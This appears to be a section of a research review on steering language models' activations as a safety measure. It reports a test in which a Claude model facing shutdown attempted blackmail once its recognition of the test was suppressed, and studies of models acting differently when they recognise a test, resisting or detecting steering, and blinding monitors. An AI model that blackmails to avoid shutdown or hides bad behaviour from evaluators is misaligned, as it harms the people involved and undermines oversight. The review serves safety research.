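Jacobians can help a controller reach its target, but they can't show whether the target is the right one. Neither can A-LQR's error bound, which covers only a feature's strength. A feature's label can be misleading. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b with features related to sycophancy and with features related to scheming. Both sets of features raised the model's evaluation awareness, its tendency to recognise a test, by a similar amount. A researcher who tried only the scheming features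 might have concluded that scheming makes a model better at recognising tests, but the results support the same conclusion about sycophancy.

Some behaviours are much easier to steer than others. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), hallucination, deception and power-seeking were among the most steerable, while steering towards complex formatting rules, such as starting every sentence with a vowel, often failed. The distance between the two sets of example activations did not predict success, so researchers cannot use it to check a vector in advance. A vector that easily amplifies deception may also not suppress it when reversed.

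The effect of a vector also varies between prompts, and in audits cited by *FishBack* it sometimes reversed. An average can hide this. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply 10 per cent of the time, and steering lowers this to 2 per cent on nine prompts out of ten but raises it to 50 per cent on the tenth. The average falls to 6.8 per cent, but an attacker who finds the tenth kind of prompt now gets a harmful reply half the time.

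### Changing an answer without creating the intended state

Steering that makes a model answer truthfully might put it in the state that normally produces truthful answers, or it might only make the right words more likely. The difference matters when the model has to use the answer in a later step.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) began with a task where they could tell these two cases apart. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. One bit of the state depended on the order of the moves. They changed the activation at that bit's token to represent the opposite value, but left the written token alone.

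If the model used the edited value, it would apply the next move to that value instead of the written value. The model did this in 80 per cent of cases in one version of the task and 91 per cent in another, compared with about 2 per cent for random edits of the same rank. Choosing a different next move changed the result to match, so the edit had not simply favoured one answer.

Shih and colleagues then tested function vectors, a form of activation addition that averages the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts demonstrating a task. On the first version of the state-tracking task, adding the vector produced the intended next state in 64 per cent of new examples. But at most 13 per cent of the vector's squared length lay in the 16 dimensions that the direct edit had used, so the two interventions gave similar answers while changing the activation in quite different ways.

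The researchers used two ordinary tasks for a comparison with the model's own activations. A Qwen model put verbs into the past tense, and a Llama model translated English words into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and had two versions, one with correct answers and one with the answers shuffled. The researchers ran the shuffled version and replaced the last token's activation at a chosen layer and all later layers with the activation from the correct version. This made the model prefer the right answer on all 64 test prompts, and its average effect is the 100 per cent mark in the table.

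| Change at the chosen layer only | Qwen | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insert the activation from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the steering vector at the natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Add the steering vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |

The natural size for a steering vector is the distance between the model's activations on the two versions of a prompt. At full strength, the steering vectors were 77 times that size in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. They changed the answer without recreating the activation the model has when it does the task properly.

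In Llama, other vectors of the same length had little effect or made the answer worse. In Qwen, the vector for a different task worked at least as well as the vector for the intended task. If a vector works, that is therefore weak evidence that it represents the task it came from, unless researchers also test other vectors of the same length.

The study covers one task and one layer per model, and the researchers picked settings where steering worked well. The relevant state may also span several tokens or layers, in which case inserting a single activation would fail even if it were part of that state. Shih and colleagues accept this limitation and claim only that successful steering need not reproduce the natural activation at the steered layer.

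Shih and colleagues did not test Jacobian-based methods. The J-lens swap of "France" for "China" comes close to passing their first test, since the answers to several different questions changed to match the new country, but swaps of numbers failed. The test is hard to design for a feature such as toxicity, because no known rule specifies what the model should compute next from a less toxic state. A-LQR penalises large pushes, which might keep the model's activations closer to natural ones, but pushes of natural size had almost no effect in Shih and colleagues' two tasks.

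### Self-correction during steering

A model can also recover from steering partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five Llama and Gemma models to explain things while steering them towards unrelated topics. In one example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability and steered it towards body positions. It started to write about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The steering was still active during this second attempt, which included an irrelevant law from optics.

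The experiment used 38 questions that all five models answered well without steering. The steering directions came from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many features, which often correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers added one such direction at a single layer for every generated token and set its strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. A separate language model looked for explicit restarts and scored each attempt.

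When steered, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4 per cent of about 4,900 answers, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8 per cent of all answers. The four smaller models improved their answers less than 1 per cent of the time. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 answers. Llama-3.3-70B improved its answers at a similar rate, 3.6 per cent, with steering vectors that the researchers computed by contrasting Wikipedia texts. These rates exclude any recovery without an explicit restart.

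When a steered model abandons an off-topic answer and restarts, the evidence suggests that it is reacting mostly to its own text rather than detecting the interference in its activations. McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of the model the beginning of an off-topic answer that the steered model had written. The unsteered copy restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the steered model. About 95 per cent of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering. Steering therefore seems both to cause the mistake and to make it harder to correct.

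Once the model is back on topic, its own recent text helps it stay there. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the steered model on-topic text to continue from, its relevance score rose from 8.7 to 30.4, compared with 54.5 after its own corrections. They conclude that on-topic text explains only about half of the recovery. But the corrections came from answers that had already improved, and this selection might account for part of the gap between the two scores.

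Instructing Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track after going off-topic raised its rate of successful self-correction under steering from 3.8 to 14.8 per cent. Such prompting could help a model withstand malicious steering, but it could also interfere with steering that its developer uses for safety.

McKenzie and colleagues tested only fixed vectors at one layer, and no Jacobian methods. Power Steering also adds a fixed vector, so models could plausibly correct themselves under it too. A-LQR is harder to predict because it measures the feature again at every token and would steer more strongly if a correction weakened it. The steering they tested was also irrelevant to the question, which gave the model an obvious mistake to correct. It is still unknown whether models correct themselves when steering makes them more honest or more cautious.

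Models can also learn to detect steering directly. Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations. The best one detected 95.5 per cent of the vectors, correctly named the concept for 71.2 per cent, and had no false positives on unsteered inputs. Although the trained models could detect steering, they were easier to steer than the originals. But researchers who use steering in safety tests cannot assume that the model is unaware of it.

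### Suppressing a model's recognition of a test

Safety tests are a good guide to ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used the J-lens to check this in a well-known scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down that day and is having an affair. As the model read the emails, the J-lens showed words such as "leverage" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional".

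Gurnee and colleagues chose 28 words and word fragments that indicate an artificial situation, such as "scenario" and "benchmark". They removed the J-lens directions for these words from the middle layers at every token and ran the model 30 times on each of six prompts. The model said that the situation was a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent. Attempted blackmail rose from none of 180 runs to 13 of 180, or about 7 per cent.

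In most of the altered runs, the model still refused to blackmail anyone, reasoning that this would be wrong whatever its own situation. Recognising the test therefore explained only part of its good behaviour. The model never attempted blackmail in the ordinary test, but this did not mean that it would never do so in a situation it took to be real.

The 7 per cent does not estimate how often the model would attempt blackmail in real use. Removing the "fake" direction may remove more than the model's ability to recognise a test, since the same direction was active when Claude models noticed a planted message or made up a software bug. Suppressing it could impair the model's judgement about deception in general. Removing the same number of unrelated directions would show how much of the change comes from the disruption alone.

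Anthropic raises a similar problem in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model and its safety tests. In passages quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company reports that suppressing the model's awareness of being evaluated modestly increased its cooperation with harmful system prompts and with misuse. The model might therefore behave worse in real use than in tests. But checking whether a request is a test may also be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, it would also check in real use, and suppression would remove a safeguard. Thezvi adds that steering reduced the awareness the model stated but had much less effect on unstated awareness, so the fall to 3 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 may overstate how much of that model's awareness was removed.

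*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, found that suppressing evaluation awareness did not raise self-preservation bias in either of the two models it steered. Steering one of them, Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, towards evaluation awareness lowered its bias score from 56.7 to 39.9 per cent. These results are compatible with the blackmail experiment. Adding awareness made Nemotron look safer, and there was little stated awareness to suppress, because the model mentioned being tested in under 1 per cent of its unsteered answers.

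The problem persists in newer models. According to the blog post *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, suppression increased deceptive behaviour in Claude Opus 4.7 more than in other recent models. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes rates of evaluation awareness as significant and says the model does not always state this awareness.

More realistic tests would help. Gurnee and colleagues scored how strongly the J-lens showed "fictional" and "simulation" in Opus 4.6. The score was higher on 12 of 16 evaluations than in real coding sessions, and higher on 10 of them than in real chat conversations. Rewriting the test prompts to resemble real use lowered the average score on each of the 11 sets of tests they tried, though the model still sometimes recognised a test.

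Evaluators can also use prompts to change whether a model believes it is being evaluated. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model that produces a marker when it believes a prompt is an evaluation. Stating in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker, and steering vectors were less effective than prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the effect of steering on stated awareness depended on the model, and that strong steering could degrade the output. A behaviour that appears with realistic prompts, an explicit instruction and steering is more likely to be genuine than one that appears only with steering.

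### Access, computation and the models tested

All of these methods need access to a model's activations, and the Jacobian calculations also need its weights. Commercial services normally give users neither. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* could not use steering on Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's weights are public, so the obstacle for that model was presumably the hardware needed to run it.

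Computing derivatives also takes a lot of memory, because a backward pass needs the intermediate results of every layer it goes through. Power Steering, the J-lens and A-LQR compute derivatives in advance, but *FishBack* has to recompute them for each prompt. For models with 8 billion parameters, even its approximation takes a few hundred partial forward passes per case, which is far too many for routine use.

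Each new model needs its own feature directions and Jacobians. The best layer and steering strength may also change, as may the cost settings that Skifstad and colleagues tuned for A-LQR. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) added J-lens vectors for 300 words to 19 open models, just over halfway through their layers. In 18 of the models, this made the chosen word the top candidate for at least 92 per cent of the words. In Qwen3-8B, it did so for only 52 per cent at that depth, but for 98.7 per cent at a later layer. A developer who updates a model would therefore have to check that the old steering settings still work.

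The same experiment is somewhat reassuring about side effects. The J-lens predicted how steering towards one word would change the probabilities of all the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.70, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. Shuffling the words reduced this to almost zero. The predictions are useful but contain many errors, and they cover only word probabilities, not the model's subsequent behaviour.

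Those 19 models had between 410 million and 14 billion parameters. The largest model tested with A-LQR was Llama-3.1-70B, and the J-lens swaps used Claude models from late 2025. By June 2026, Anthropic was comparing Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, so even the strongest steered models were several releases behind. Larger models may also be harder to steer. McKenzie and colleagues saw the most self-correction in their largest model and cite earlier work in which contrastive activation addition became less effective as models grew. They could not separate the effect of size from differences in architecture and training.

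Anthropic steers its own models as part of testing them. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes suppressing evaluation awareness in long audits and in honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic calls its interpretability methods "practical tools for investigating model behavior". No developer appears to have documented using Jacobian-based steering to control a model that the public uses.

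### Misuse and accidental harm

Steering methods, including those based on Jacobians, can weaken a model's refusals, and *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that this can happen as a side effect of steering for another purpose. These methods require access to a model's weights and activations, which prevents ordinary users from applying them to closed models but not to open ones. Anyone with the weights can usually also retrain the model, so steering mainly makes misuse cheaper and quicker.

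Accidental harm is a more direct problem for developers who want to use steering as a safeguard. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that some steering vectors made models broadly misaligned while their text stayed fluent, so checking text quality would not reveal the damage. The paper recommends that safety evaluations cover the model with steering applied as it will be in deployment, not just the model's weights.

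It may be possible to reduce these side effects. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) learns which part of a vector harms safety and removes it while keeping most of the intended effect. *FishBack*'s least-disturbing push minimises the change in next-token probabilities on the current prompt, but that prompt is usually harmless, so a small change there does not show that the model would still refuse a dangerous request.

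### Steering as one safeguard among several

Steering has practical advantages over retraining. A developer can switch it on for only some conversations, adjust its strength immediately, and remove it completely. It also acts before the model has written anything, while an output filter can only check text the model has already produced. These are good reasons to add steering to a system that already has safety training, monitoring and limits on what the model can do.

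How much steering adds to other safeguards depends on whether it fails in the same cases as they do. Suppose steering prevents 80 per cent of harmful replies and a filter, tested separately, catches 90 per cent. If their failures are independent, 2 per cent get through. If steering prevents none of the replies that the filter would miss, 10 per cent get through, the same as with the filter alone.

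A monitor based on the J-lens would be a poor safeguard for J-lens steering because both would miss concepts that have no single-token name and behaviour so well practised that it bypasses the word directions. Partly for these reasons, Gurnee and colleagues do not consider J-lens monitoring sufficient by itself. Steering could also make the monitor less reliable. If it removed the direction for "fraud", the monitor would stop showing the word whether or not the fraud stopped.

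Steering can also help check other safeguards. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections whenever someone interrupted a task and asked for one. Even in tests without interruptions, its dishonesty score for reports on fabricated software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the J-lens directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, so most of the improvement depended on those directions. This is useful to know before relying on the training.

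Current studies do not provide enough evidence to rely on steering to prevent serious harm. Tests on unfamiliar inputs should use subjects, languages and formats that were not used to choose the steering direction or strength, and should report results for the worst-performing group as well as the average. They also need many prompts. If a test of N independent prompts finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95 per cent confidence. A thousand prompts without a failure can therefore rule out rates above about 0.3 per cent, but showing that failures occur less than once in 10,000 prompts would take about 30,000 prompts without a failure.

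Long agentic tasks, in which a model takes many actions with little supervision, are even more demanding. Skifstad and colleagues' toxicity test stopped after 100 tokens, but an agent may take hundreds of steps, and each steered token affects the ones that follow. If steering failed independently at 0.1 per cent of steps, a task with 1,000 steps would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure. Tests would need to follow whole tasks and count harmful actions, including any that occur after the model reverts to its unsteered behaviour. They should also measure how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes, because A-LQR sometimes reduced the model's knowledge.

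A fixed set of jailbreak prompts is not an adequate test of steering against adversarial users, because attackers change their approach when one fails. Testers should know that the system uses steering and have time to search for inputs on which steering fails or has the opposite effect. A-LQR's linear predictions were already less accurate on ordinary jailbreak prompts. The most informative comparison would give testers equal time to attack the complete system with and without steering, since a safeguard that looks effective alone may add little protection beyond the other safeguards.
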